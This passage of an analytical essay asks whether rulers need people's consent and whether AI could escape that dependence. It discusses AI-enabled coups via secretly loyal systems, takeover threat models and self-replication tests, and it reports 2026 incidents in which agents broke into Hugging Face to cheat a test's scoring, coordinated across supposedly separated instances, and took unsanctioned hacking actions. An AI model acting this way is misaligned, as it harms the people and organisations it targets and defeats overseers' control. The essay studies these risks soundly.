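The best-known test of these ideas compares peaceful and armed resistance. When the political scientist Erica Chenoweth began studying the question in 2006, she suspected that only violence had ever achieved major political change, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019). Chenoweth and Maria Stephan then collected data on 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), they reported that 53% of the major nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They counted only durable, organised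 series of events with a particular target and goal, and judged success by comparing what each group demanded with what it got. Among campaigns that faced a crackdown, the nonviolent ones were six times as likely to succeed, according to their 2009 summary.

They offer two main explanations. Peaceful campaigns attract more people, and violence against unarmed people tends to backfire, because it makes soldiers, police and officials less willing to carry on. A soldier who defects to a guerrilla army may also get killed by the people he is trying to join. Strikes and boycotts often damage a regime more than huge demonstrations do, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). Sharp's theory would predict this, since a strike, unlike a march, takes away something the ruler needs.

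The figures are good evidence that governments with armies still depend on other people, but weaker evidence that people can free themselves by refusing to cooperate. Almost half of the nonviolent campaigns fell short of full success, though some won part of what they wanted. Movements also choose their methods, so peaceful ones may have tended to arise where the government was already weak. Waging Nonviolence (2017) reports that 23% of nonviolent campaigns and 68% of violent ones faced mass killings between 1955 and 2013. Peaceful methods may have made governments less likely to kill, or people may have taken up arms where the government was already more willing to kill. The data also leave out populations controlled so tightly that no major campaign began. A typical subject people's chance of success is therefore probably lower than 53%.

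Revolutions have also become less likely to succeed. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded, according to Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*. Peaceful resistance used to succeed about twice as often as violence and now succeeds about four times as often. Harvard's Ash Center reports on its *Nonviolent Action Lab* page that governments have defeated about 90% of mass movements for democracy since 2010. The two sources may cover different sets of movements.

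In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth blames the recent decline in nonviolent movements' success on both cleverer governments and changes in the movements. Successful movements of the 1980s and 1990s were larger at their peak than recent ones, which have relied heavily on street protests that are easy to organise but don't necessarily harm the ruler. Chenoweth also thinks that a successful movement has to win over members of the security forces, because they decide how violent the confrontation will be. On this account, ordinary people often win by changing the minds of the enforcers, which depends on the enforcers being people who can be persuaded.

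### Slavery, occupation and extermination

Plantation slavery is a problem for the idea that domination rests on consent. Slaves often outnumbered their masters and had no reason to want the system to continue. Arendt replies that slavery rested on the organised solidarity of the masters, who could count on each other against any slave who resisted. If she is right, rulers still need somebody's cooperation, but La Boétie was wrong to claim that the oppressed can free themselves simply by deciding to.

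In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, the planters depended on slaves' labour, but the slaves could exploit this only once they had an organisation and an army. In the 1780s roughly nine in ten of the colony's people were slaves. Many worked slowly, damaged equipment or ran away, but the planters still got their sugar for about a century. In 1791 the slaves revolted together, and after thirteen years of war they founded Haiti, though most slave revolts elsewhere failed.

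A military occupier has a different advantage because it brings its enforcers from home. The occupied population can't order them to mutiny, and may not even speak their language. La Boétie himself made an exception for conquest, saying that nobody should be surprised when a nation obeys a clique it has to serve because it lost a war, as Athens served the Thirty Tyrants. *The Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, on Libertarianism.org, quotes his account of how the first generation then submits to force and later generations obey willingly because they have never known anything else.

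Arendt thinks an occupier can easily dominate a nation with a feeble government and no experience of exercising power. Elsewhere, the occupier will quickly look for local collaborators to govern for it, as the Germans did with Vidkun Quisling in Norway. This suggests that running a country by force alone takes a lot of resources. Yet she also says that Soviet tanks could dominate the Czechoslovaks in 1968, with difficulty, despite entirely nonviolent resistance. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge in a footnote that differences of language, religion and culture between a movement and its opponents could reduce the movement's leverage. Soldiers may find it easier to shoot people they don't think of as their own.

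Extermination is the worst case for the theory. The killers don't want anything that the victims could withhold, so a strike would be useless. Arendt says that if Gandhi had faced Stalin's Russia or Hitler's Germany instead of England, the result would have been "massacre and submission". But mass murder has required many other people to cooperate, including police to round up the victims, clerks to keep the lists and railway workers to run the trains.

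Refusal by people other than the victims can therefore save lives. Bernstein notes in *Violence* that Arendt singled out Denmark as a case where nonviolent protest worked against the deportation of Jews. In 1943, Danes warned and hid their Jewish neighbours, most of whom escaped by boat to Sweden. Denmark had unusually good conditions for this, including a neutral country nearby. Victims whose neighbours were indifferent or helped the killers had no comparable protection.

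### Does a farmer need the consent of a cow?

Human control of livestock fits the theory even worse. A shepherd with a couple of dogs can move hundreds of sheep, though the sheep don't recognise his authority. La Boétie uses the horse to show that all creatures love freedom. He takes its biting the bit and rearing at the spur as proof that it obeys only "under constraint". But people have ridden horses for thousands of years despite this resistance, which suggests that domination can last without the willing participation of the dominated.

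Horses can gain almost no leverage by refusing to work, though someone could say that a horse consents in the broad sense, because it could refuse to move and take a beating. Horses can't organize, and a farmer who finds one too stubborn can sell it, shoot it or breed from a calmer one. Some animals provide what people want without doing very much, as when a sheep grows wool.

Farming requires cooperation among humans, who buy feed, respect each other's fences and punish cattle thieves. This resembles Arendt's account of slavery, with the farmers as the united masters. But the premise of rough equality does not hold between humans and sheep. One unarmed man could never control a hundred others by his own strength, but one shepherd with dogs and fences can control a hundred sheep without any of them acting as guards or informers.

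The comparison with farm animals is weaker for skilled work. Farmers mostly want animals' bodies, strength, or products such as milk, but a ruler who wants skilled human work needs people to apply their minds to it. Forcing an engineer to design a bridge would be much harder than driving an ox to plough, because the engineer can make a deliberate mistake that the overseer may not notice. If the ruler has no use for skilled work, or can get it elsewhere, people lose this advantage over the ox.

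### Cortés and his allies

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, uses the Spanish conquest of Mexico as a precedent for AI takeover. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and by 1521 he had overthrown an empire of millions. He had steel, guns, horses and cunning, but his technology was not advanced enough for 500 men to defeat the whole empire in an open fight. Kokotajlo argues that a newcomer with a fairly small advantage may be able to take over a much larger society, so an AI might not need to be overwhelmingly superior to do the same.

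The usual reply is that Cortés needed far more than his 500 men to conquer the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, joined him, as did other peoples who resented Aztec rule. When the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of them, the survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala. The next year, after smallpox had killed much of the capital's population, about a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of native fighters besieged the city. If the Tlaxcalans had turned Cortés away after his retreat, he would probably have died.

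The conquest was partly political, because Cortés used alliances. After disease, the most important factor may have been his ability to find people with a grievance and get them to fight for him. Showing that an AI could dominate humans without their cooperation therefore requires a different example.

The precedent is still worrying despite this reply. The Tlaxcalans had a veto over Cortés in 1519 and 1520, when he needed them, but none over Spanish rule a few decades later, by which time more Spaniards had arrived and epidemics had devastated the local population. Tlaxcala kept some privileges, but it became subject to the Spanish crown like its old enemies. Its people chose to cooperate to defeat a rival, and could not undo the results. An AI that needed human allies at the start might be dangerous for the same reason, since each group could gain by helping it against another.

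Cortés is also a selected example, since people remember him because he won. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of the party reached Mexico alive. Kokotajlo's other examples, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean, show that Mexico wasn't a unique fluke. But we can't learn from these successes how often a small band with a modest advantage succeeds, which we would want to know to judge an AI's chances.

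### Can people simply stop obeying?

People who all want to be free may still obey a ruler because each expects the others to obey. La Boétie misses this when he writes as if freedom required only a wish. Suppose a dictator has 100 guards, and it would take 60 of them to overthrow him. If fewer than 60 refuse an order, the rest shoot those who did. A guard who expects only a few others to refuse is safer obeying, even if all 100 hate the dictator. The dictator depends on his guards completely, but none of them has any power over him alone. Hume seems to have seen this, since he says that a ruler's power may rest on "the presumed opinion of others" as well as our own.

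Brian Martin, a social scientist sympathetic to nonviolent action, makes a broader version of the criticism in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989). He objects that Sharp divides society into rulers and subjects, when most people live inside structures that don't divide that way. In a bureaucracy, nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates. Factory workers could in principle walk out and start production somewhere else, but the owner of the new site would call the police and the old firm would hire replacements. Martin says that women could not "turn off" male domination by withdrawing their consent, because it runs through upbringing, work, violence and the law.

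People also have reasons to obey besides fear. A system that exploits workers may still pay them more than their parents earned. Differences in wages, status and ethnicity divide them, and a government can blame foreigners for whatever has gone wrong. Technology also matters, because a community that grows its own food can hold out much longer than one that depends on outside supplies.

Sharp partly answers this. He accepts that when subjects have no independent organisation, rulers can deal with them "one by one". He therefore thinks a free society needs strong unions, churches, towns and other bodies that could resist the government. Martin replies that such bodies don't always side with the people against the ruler. Many trade unions, for example, have opposed strikes by their own members. Even so, Martin thinks Sharp's theory is more useful to activists than more sophisticated theories,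 because it suggests actions they can take.

He also defends it against the objection that modern states are so powerful that popular support hardly matters. He says this objection wrongly assumes that only people outside the state can withdraw consent, whereas Sharp includes police and soldiers. This is a fair defence of Sharp, but it means that the theory works against a powerful state only because the state has to use people as its police and soldiers.

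A ruler can also attack people's ability to organise. Arendt observes that terror works only when it has broken up all organised opposition, and that informers keep people apart because anybody might be one. A ruler who could watch everyone all the time would make it very hard for 60 guards to discover that they agreed. Each guard could still physically refuse an order, but the guards could rarely coordinate a refusal.

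### Labour and land

Whether domination requires consent therefore depends on what the ruler wants. A ruler who wants people's labour needs their cooperation, and needs more of it for work that takes skill and judgement. Terror can extract a good deal of labour, but Arendt thinks Soviet officials abandoned Stalin's methods because they realised that continuing them would paralyse the whole country.

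A ruler who wants people out of the way needs much less from them. British settlers in much of Australia wanted land more than labour, so Aboriginal people could not have stopped them by refusing to work. To drive people off their land or kill them, a ruler needs only enforcers who will do it and enough people to supply those enforcers. Bales draws a similar distinction between an AI that wants power over people and one that wants resources. In all these historical cases, though, the enforcers were human, and a large enough mutiny would have ended the domination.

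Arendt writes that no government has ever relied exclusively on the means of violence, but she saw that this might not always hold. "Only the development of robot soldiers", she says, "could change this fundamental ascendancy of power over violence." She thinks they would take people out of the fighting altogether and might "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". Her earlier essay *Reflections on Violence* (1969) cites a prediction, wrong about the date, that robot soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years".

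In Arendt's exception, the man with the button can destroy anyone he likes, but she does not say that he can govern people or make them work. She was also imagining a human tyrant who no longer needed soldiers, not a machine acting without a human ruler. Roger Berkowitz applies the passage to drones in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013). He points out that people still have to build, program and maintain the machines, but he thinks programmers and electricians would find their jobs much easier to justify to themselves than soldiers and secret police do, because they would not have to arrest or kill anyone in person.

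## Could AI replace the people whose cooperation rulers need?

Human rulers have depended on consent because no ruler could do the work of an army, a tax office and a power company alone. AI might be able to do that work. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd protects it only if nothing else will fire in his place, and a strike hurts a government only if the work stops. If machines did whatever people refused to do, withdrawing cooperation would do little to weaken a ruler. This is the main reply to the consent argument, and it is compatible with nearly everything La Boétie and his successors said about the past.

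The machines might take their orders from a person or from an AI. Researchers have studied the first case in more detail.

### Coups with obedient AI

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, describes how a few people could use AI to take over a country. Davidson and his co-authors think rulers could stop depending on other people once AI surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. They expect the plotters to be heads of AI projects, heads of state or military officials, and they think a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

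The simplest method is to replace staff with AI systems that obey one person. A president could push for military AI that follows his orders even when they are illegal, and the armed forces could rush to accept it because of rivalry with other countries. A plotter would not need the entire army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of it.

Another method is to hide the loyalty. In the report's invented example, the head of a government AI project replaces his researchers with systems that answer only to him. He has them build a secret loyalty to himself into each new generation of AI, and the armed forces later buy drones and tanks whose AI has this loyalty. When he sends robots to surround the White House, the generals can't override his orders. Researchers have already trained small-scale "sleeper agents", AI models that conceal a goal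 until they get a chance to act on it.

A plotter might also have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's. He could use it to plan the coup, hack robots the army already has, or design new weapons without engineers who might alert the press.

All three methods need machines that can do a soldier's job, and armies are still a long way from having them. Drones have done much of the killing in the war in Ukraine, but people load, launch and repair them, and have steered most of them. In the invented example, years of safety tests must also miss the hidden loyalty, and generals must buy weapons that no human can override. Engineers, inspectors and generals could refuse at each of these points, but their refusal would hardly matter once the machines were in service, much as the Tlaxcalans could have stopped Cortés only while he still needed them.

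### How many people does a ruler have to replace?

A ruler could escape an army's veto by automating only part of it. In the earlier example, a dictator has 100 guards, and 60 would have to turn on him to overthrow him. If he replaced 41 of them with machines that always obey and each fight as well as one guard, only 59 human guards would be left, and he would survive even if they all turned on him. In selectorate theory's terms, he would no longer need a winning coalition among his guards.

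Workers could keep their veto for longer, because an economy needs many kinds of work that can't replace one another. If machines did nine out of ten essential jobs, the people who did the tenth could still stop the economy by striking. But there would be fewer of them, so the ruler could watch them more closely and pay them better. If they were a few thousand well-paid power-station engineers, for example, they might not want to strike on behalf of anyone else.

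So people could lose the protection they get from reluctant soldiers well before they lose the protection they get from being useful. It is unclear how well being useful would protect them on its own. Chenoweth found that successful movements usually need some soldiers to change sides, and strikers could not hope for that from loyal machines.

### What changes when the AI seizes power itself?

A human who stages a coup with AI has to trust it. One participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotter can't easily have people supervise the AI, because most people would oppose the plot. If the AI had aims of its own, the coup would give it an excellent opportunity to pursue them. The participant concludes that an AI that handed power back to the plotter must be quite well aligned. Another disagrees, because a misaligned AI might keep the human leader in place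 while he was useful and discard him later. It would then be hard to say whether a human or an AI had taken over.

The first premise of the consent argument fails if the AI is the ruler. La Boétie's tyrant had only two eyes and two hands, but an AI could see and act through every camera and robot it controlled. It might still depend on a kind of consent if it worked through many copies, since some could refuse. That would help people only if the copies that refused sided with them.

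An AI also lacks the official position that most human plotters start with. A president can order the army to buy robots, but an AI without authority would have to take over robots the army had already bought, or take over a factory and make its own.

An AI that took over existing robots would need nobody's cooperation at the time, but this would work only if people had already built and deployed enough robots and connected them to networks the AI could reach. Those people would have supplied the AI's weapons without agreeing to be ruled by it. In a gradual transfer of control, by contrast, people knowingly give AI the authority to decide.

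Davidson and his co-authors say that the threat from AI acting for itself closely resembles the threat from human plotters, and that many of the same precautions would help against both. Auditors who check an AI for secret loyalty to a chief executive might also find goals that nobody intended it to have. Tight security would make it harder for an insider or an AI to tamper with training.

### Means that nobody can foresee

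Everything so far assumes that an AI would need soldiers, or machines that do what soldiers do. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that it is a mistake to assume anything so specific, because a superintelligence would find means that people cannot foresee. Someone playing against Stockfish, a leading chess program, can be almost certain of losing but unable to say which moves will beat him, because predicting them would require playing as well as Stockfish does.

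Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an Aztec who sees the first Spanish ships arrive. He might guess that the strangers were dangerous, but probably not that they had sticks that could kill a man at a distance. They expect the biggest surprises in fields that people understand poorly, such as biology. In an earlier essay, Yudkowsky used the example of a medieval engineer who is given the plans for an air conditioner and still does not understand why cold air comes out.

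This argument should not persuade anyone by itself, because people can make it about anything they fear, and no failure to find evidence would count against it. For example, someone convinced that a secret society runs the world can also say that its methods are beyond our understanding, and treat the failure to find a workable plan as proof of how clever the society is.

Unlike the believer in a secret society, Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason to expect good plans from a superintelligence. People trust the chess program Stockfish to win because it has repeatedly beaten strong players. A superintelligence, if one existed, would by definition outperform large organisations at most cognitive tasks. Our failure to think of its plan is therefore weak evidence that it wouldn't have one.

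But in the chess example, both sides also start with the same pieces. Strong programs can beat grandmasters after giving up a knight, but no program can win with only a king, because a lone king can't give checkmate. Skill makes up for only some disadvantages, and the dispute is largely about what resources an AI would start with. The Aztec example has a similar weakness, because although the guns surprised the Aztecs, Cortés still needed tens of thousands of allies to beat them.

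However surprising its plan, an AI would also still need chips and electricity.

### What does AI need from people?

AI runs in data centres that people build, power, cool and repair. If people stopped, some effects would appear within minutes and others would take years.

| What AI needs | What would probably happen if people stopped providing it |
|---|---|
| Cooling | Densely packed chips would overheat and shut down within minutes |
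| Electricity from the grid | Batteries and diesel generators would keep a typical data centre running for a day or a few days |
| Repairs | Chips, fans and cables would fail one by one, and capacity would shrink over months and years |
| New chips | Existing chips would go on working, but AI could no longer expand |

Some of these problems have partial solutions. An AI might survive in a small data centre with its own solar panels and batteries, which could run for years with little attention. Software can also deal with many faults. While training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Hardware caused most of them, and software restarted the job in nearly every case. But software can't replace a dead chip. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in under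 seven years.

Making new chips would be much harder than keeping old ones running. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, had more than 80,000 employees at the end of 2024. It depends on machines from ASML, a Dutch company with over 40,000 employees and about 5,000 suppliers, including Zeiss, whose mirror-making methods are unwritten. These companies also depend on mines, chemical plants, ports and power stations, each with its own suppliers.

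To operate without people, an AI would have to automate enough of this network to keep itself running, including the repair of its machines. It would not need farms, schools or hospitals, and it might find simpler ways to make chips. But it would have to automate every step that its own method required. If robots couldn't do even one of those jobs, the AI would still depend on the people who could.

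### Could robots build the robots?

*Beyond chatbots* (2025), an article from the Swiss business school IMD, describes a factory near Mount Fuji where the Japanese company FANUC has used robots to assemble other robots since 2001. The factory is fully automated and runs day and night, but it has not led to runaway growth, because it only assembles the robots. Other firms have to make the motors, steel and chips, and people decide how many robots to build and where to send them.

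About 4.7 million industrial robots were in use in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most do a narrow range of tasks in places that people have arranged to suit them. Third Way's *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, a think-tank memo, says that robots are improving quickly and that carmakers such as Hyundai and Mercedes-Benz now simulate entire plants in software, but it still treats useful consumer robots as a future development. Robots that can't yet be trusted with housework are unlikely to be able to repair a transformer in a storm. Nobody has shown robots running a supply chain from the mine to the finished chip.

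Robots might improve much faster if AI did the research. Forethought calls the result an industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more automated factories. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, divides it into three phases. In the first, AI tells human workers what to do. In the second, robots and factories can reproduce themselves without human labour. The third uses atomically precise manufacturing, which builds things atom by atom. The paper also discusses the case for an economy that doubles every week and the limits that natural resources would impose.

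*The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Davidson and Hadshar, gives rough figures for each phase. They think AI-directed human labour could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories using current physical technology could reproduce themselves about once a year, and would get faster with experience. Very small machines might eventually do it in days or weeks, though nobody has built such machines.

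How soon robots could match the human workforce depends heavily on how quickly their number doubles. Suppose, very generously, that each of today's 4.7 million industrial robots could do one person's work. Matching the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would take between nine and ten doublings, which is about ten years if robots double every year and about ten weeks if they double every week. If 50 million robots could run the industries that AI needs, a figure chosen only for illustration, three or four doublings would be enough.

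Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason to agree is that a factory can double output by building a copy of itself, without any new ideas. Better software usually needs new ideas, which may get harder to find. But a factory also needs land, ore and energy, and it takes time to build no matter how clever the designer is.

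They also ask whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined and gain a decisive strategic advantage. A government could try this on its own territory, using its own laws and police. An AI acting against people's wishes would find it much harder. During the first phase it would need human workers to follow its instructions, which is a political mechanism even if it pays them well. Large factories are also easy to bomb, and because satellites can see them, they are far harder to hide than a few copies of an AI on rented computers.

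### Destroying human power and surviving afterwards

An AI might be able to destroy human power long before it could survive without human help. Wrecking a country's electricity supply is far easier than rebuilding it, and an attack that left people unable to organise would probably also leave nobody to repair the data centres. An AI that did this would not achieve dominance, because dominance has to last.

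This gives any AI that needs to survive a reason not to attack too soon. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that it has to wait, but they think people's usefulness would only delay their defeat. In the story in the middle of their book, the AI needs human labour at first. It spreads a disease that leaves the survivors dependent on its treatments, and robots gradually take over their work.

An AI would not need to keep everyone alive and working, either. It could spare only the engineers and miners it depended on, and threaten or pay them to work. La Boétie's argument would apply to these workers, since they could refuse or quietly do their jobs badly. But an AI that was better than any engineer would be more likely than a human overseer to notice a deliberate mistake. These workers' leverage would also shrink as robots learned their jobs, so they would have to use it early, when they might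 not yet know they were in a struggle with the AI.

Dependence on people also does not deter every AI. An AI whose goal would be complete within a week would not need the power grid to be working a year later. Another might attack because it wrongly believed it could manage without people. Either attack would be catastrophic for people even though it would fail to achieve dominance.

The physical evidence therefore counts strongly against an AI ruling without people in the next few years, unless robots improve very quickly or the AI finds a much simpler way to sustain itself. It counts less against an AI doing terrible damage, and it has little bearing on whether AI could take control of computers, which would require neither mines nor robots.

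### Access without permission in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, gained access to computers without authorisation. The largest occurred in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three outside researchers, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, investigated the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

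The agents seem to have been trying to cheat on a test. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and their data left out a small part of the agents' activity, so the details may change.

This bears on the earlier question of whether copies of an AI would work together. Some agents, without being told to, risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the group. This makes large-scale cooperation between AI systems look much less speculative than it did a year ago. But many of the agents were stuck on the same kind of problem and stood to gain from the same solution, so their behaviour is weaker evidence about what copies would do if their interests conflicted.

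The agents gained access but did not try to keep it. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, notes in Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* that they did not copy their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or look for other computers to run on. They stayed on OpenAI's machines, where somebody could have shut them down. A failed attempt to survive a shutdown would have been more reassuring. Because they did not try, the incident shows almost nothing about whether such agents could hold out against people determined to stop them.

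Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had a smaller incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, but the project's volunteer maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

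AISI ended every run within an hour of its first security alert, but the behaviour had begun about three days earlier, and nobody had been monitoring the test as it ran. Several attempts nearly worked, and human vigilance stopped them. AISI had also given the agents internet access and turned off some of their safety filters, and it doesn't know how far they understood that their targets were real. We therefore can't infer from the figures how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

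The attempt on the software project was political in the sense used here because it needed a person to approve the code, and it failed when that person refused. The break-in at Hugging Face didn't need anyone's approval, and it succeeded. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that an AI without authority will get further where it can act directly on machines.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

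Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, takes a much darker view of the attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity, she says that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company within another six months. They could then weaken the company's security, recruit newer models and slowly gain control of its research. By that time governments and armies might depend completely on the company's systems, which would let the agents seize physical power.

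One reader replied that most of the ways an AI could take over, such as a sudden robot coup, would not be available in six months. Another thought she had meant only that the first step could happen by then, which seems the fairer reading. Even so, her "more than halfway" is a feeling about how agents behave and does not measure how close they are to controlling anything physical. The last step in her account also requires governments to have made themselves dependent on AI, which they could still decide not to do.

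### Could people still switch it off?

People can shut down an AI only if they know where it is running. If it could copy itself to other computers, shutting down one company's machines would not be enough.

AISI tests AI models for some of the skills this would take. Success on its self-replication tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* stresses that the settings were controlled and simplified. Models did well at the early stages and struggled with later ones. The tests check each skill separately. AISI says that a model that failed them probably could not replicate by itself, but that even one that passed them all might not be able to.

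In May 2026, Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested whether AI models could hack computers and copy themselves onto them. The best models succeeded 81% of the time, up from 6% a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. In one run, a model spread from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, taking about 50 minutes for each move. The researchers warned that switching off one infected computer would not stop a model that had already copied itself, according to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026).

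The target computers all had security weaknesses, and nobody was trying to defend them. The model that crossed the world was also fairly small. The most capable models need far more computing power, so a stolen copy could run in fewer places, and the owners of the computers would be more likely to notice it.

Computing power also costs money, which Ball calls the only built-in limit on how far AI agents could multiply. He still thinks some will inevitably become "self-sovereign", the term *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses for AI that can pay for and extend its own operation. Such agents could be spread across dozens of cloud companies, with no single place to turn them off. Ball expects some to do freelance work and others to turn to crime. He thinks today's best systems may already have the necessary abilities.

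That is a prediction, and nobody has yet reported an agent operating this way for long. Ball doesn't think human extinction is likely, and he expects some self-sovereign agents to be useful members of the economy. An agent that pays its own bills is still far from ruling anyone, because it would need cloud companies to sell it computing power, banks to move its money and customers to buy its work.

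All of these people could withhold their cooperation if they knew whom they were dealing with. A cloud company that mistakes an agent for an ordinary customer can't make that choice. Ball proposes that every agent have a permanent identity that either leads back to a responsible person or shows that no one is responsible for it. Companies could then refuse to serve agents that break the law, and freeze their assets. He would also make it hard for agents without owners to buy property or operate heavy machinery. He wouldn't ban them, because an agent that couldn't earn money legally would have more reason to steal it.

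Nobody has built such a system, and Ball doubts that America is capable of it. It would give people back the ability to refuse, but only if companies in enough countries took part, and it would not stop agents that hacked into computers instead of renting them.

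## Could AI gain power lawfully, with people's consent?

If nobody can rule without other people's cooperation, an AI that set out to rule would need it too, but this protects people only if they would refuse. Hitler and Putin both first gained power through democratic processes and then gradually removed the checks on it, as Eisenpress (2024) points out in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. By the time many people wanted to refuse, refusing had become dangerous. An AI might win cooperation by persuading people, running firms that outcompete theirs, or doing work they choose to hand over, all of which could be legal.

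### Can AI talk people into things?

AI already persuades people better than professional persuaders do in typed conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, paid online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale. They then chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person who was trying to change their mind, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of participants who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

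The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, but AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Forty-three debaters came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, they still moved opinion by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

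The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims also changed opinion more, and the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

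In another experiment, participants could give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus. The human persuaders were eighteen canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

This is strong evidence about short written conversations, but winning political authority is a very different task. Five to ten months after the opinion studies, the AI's effect on participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A ruler needs people to keep obeying for years, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or wear off each time.

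Each participant also heard only one side. In an election, both parties could use equally persuasive AI, and much of the effect might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that power could then go to the companies that supply the AI, since they can decide which positions it argues for. The stakes were also low, since giving away 21p of an unexpected pound is much easier than giving a machine command of the police. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

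However, an AI might not have to persuade a whole electorate. According to selectorate theory, a ruler needs the support of only a winning coalition, so an AI trusted by a president and a few dozen officials could have great influence without holding office. We can learn little about this from the experiments. Officials are used to lobbying and have rival advisers, which should make them harder to persuade than the participants were. But the participants were talking to strangers, whereas an AI that had given an official good advice for three years could point to its record.

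### Who would own the automated firms?

Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means. Those firms would depend on the consent of customers, lenders and courts. Whether AI gained power over people this way would depend largely on who owned the firms and who made their decisions.

If people did both, inequality might become extreme, but it would be some humans gaining power over others. It is harder to say who is in charge when people own the shares and AI makes the decisions. Eisenpress expects competition to push companies towards AI managers, because those without them risk losing to those that have them. For example, if a freight company's directors insist on reading every contract while a rival's AI agrees terms in seconds, the slower company may have to stop reading contracts or go out of business.

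The owners could still sack the AI. But if every competent replacement were also an AI, they could choose only which AI ran the company. They would also have to notice that something was wrong, and an AI that controlled the accounts would be well placed to keep them happy with good dividends. The law generally doesn't let software own property, so to own a firm outright, an AI would need a human to act as its front or a change in the law.

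In a market, people consent to individual transactions but not to their combined effect. A shopkeeper who picks the cheapest freight company agrees only to have some boxes delivered, yet millions of choices like hers could produce a world in which no human knows how to run a port. She could boycott automated firms, but she would pay more and achieve nothing unless many others joined her. A dictator's guards have the same problem when each waits for the rest to mutiny.

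Outselling everyone else is still far from ruling them, since a successful firm can't normally tax or imprison anyone. But the English East India Company began as a trading business and became a ruler. In 1765, after defeating the Mughal emperor and his allies in battle, it obtained from him the legal right to collect Bengal's taxes. The emperor never regained that right, and the company ruled until a stronger government, Britain's, ended its rule in 1858. The company had its own army, so it did not rise through peaceful competition. An automated firm without an army would depend much more on governments to protect its property, which would give governments leverage over it for as long as people controlled those governments.

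### Handing over the work

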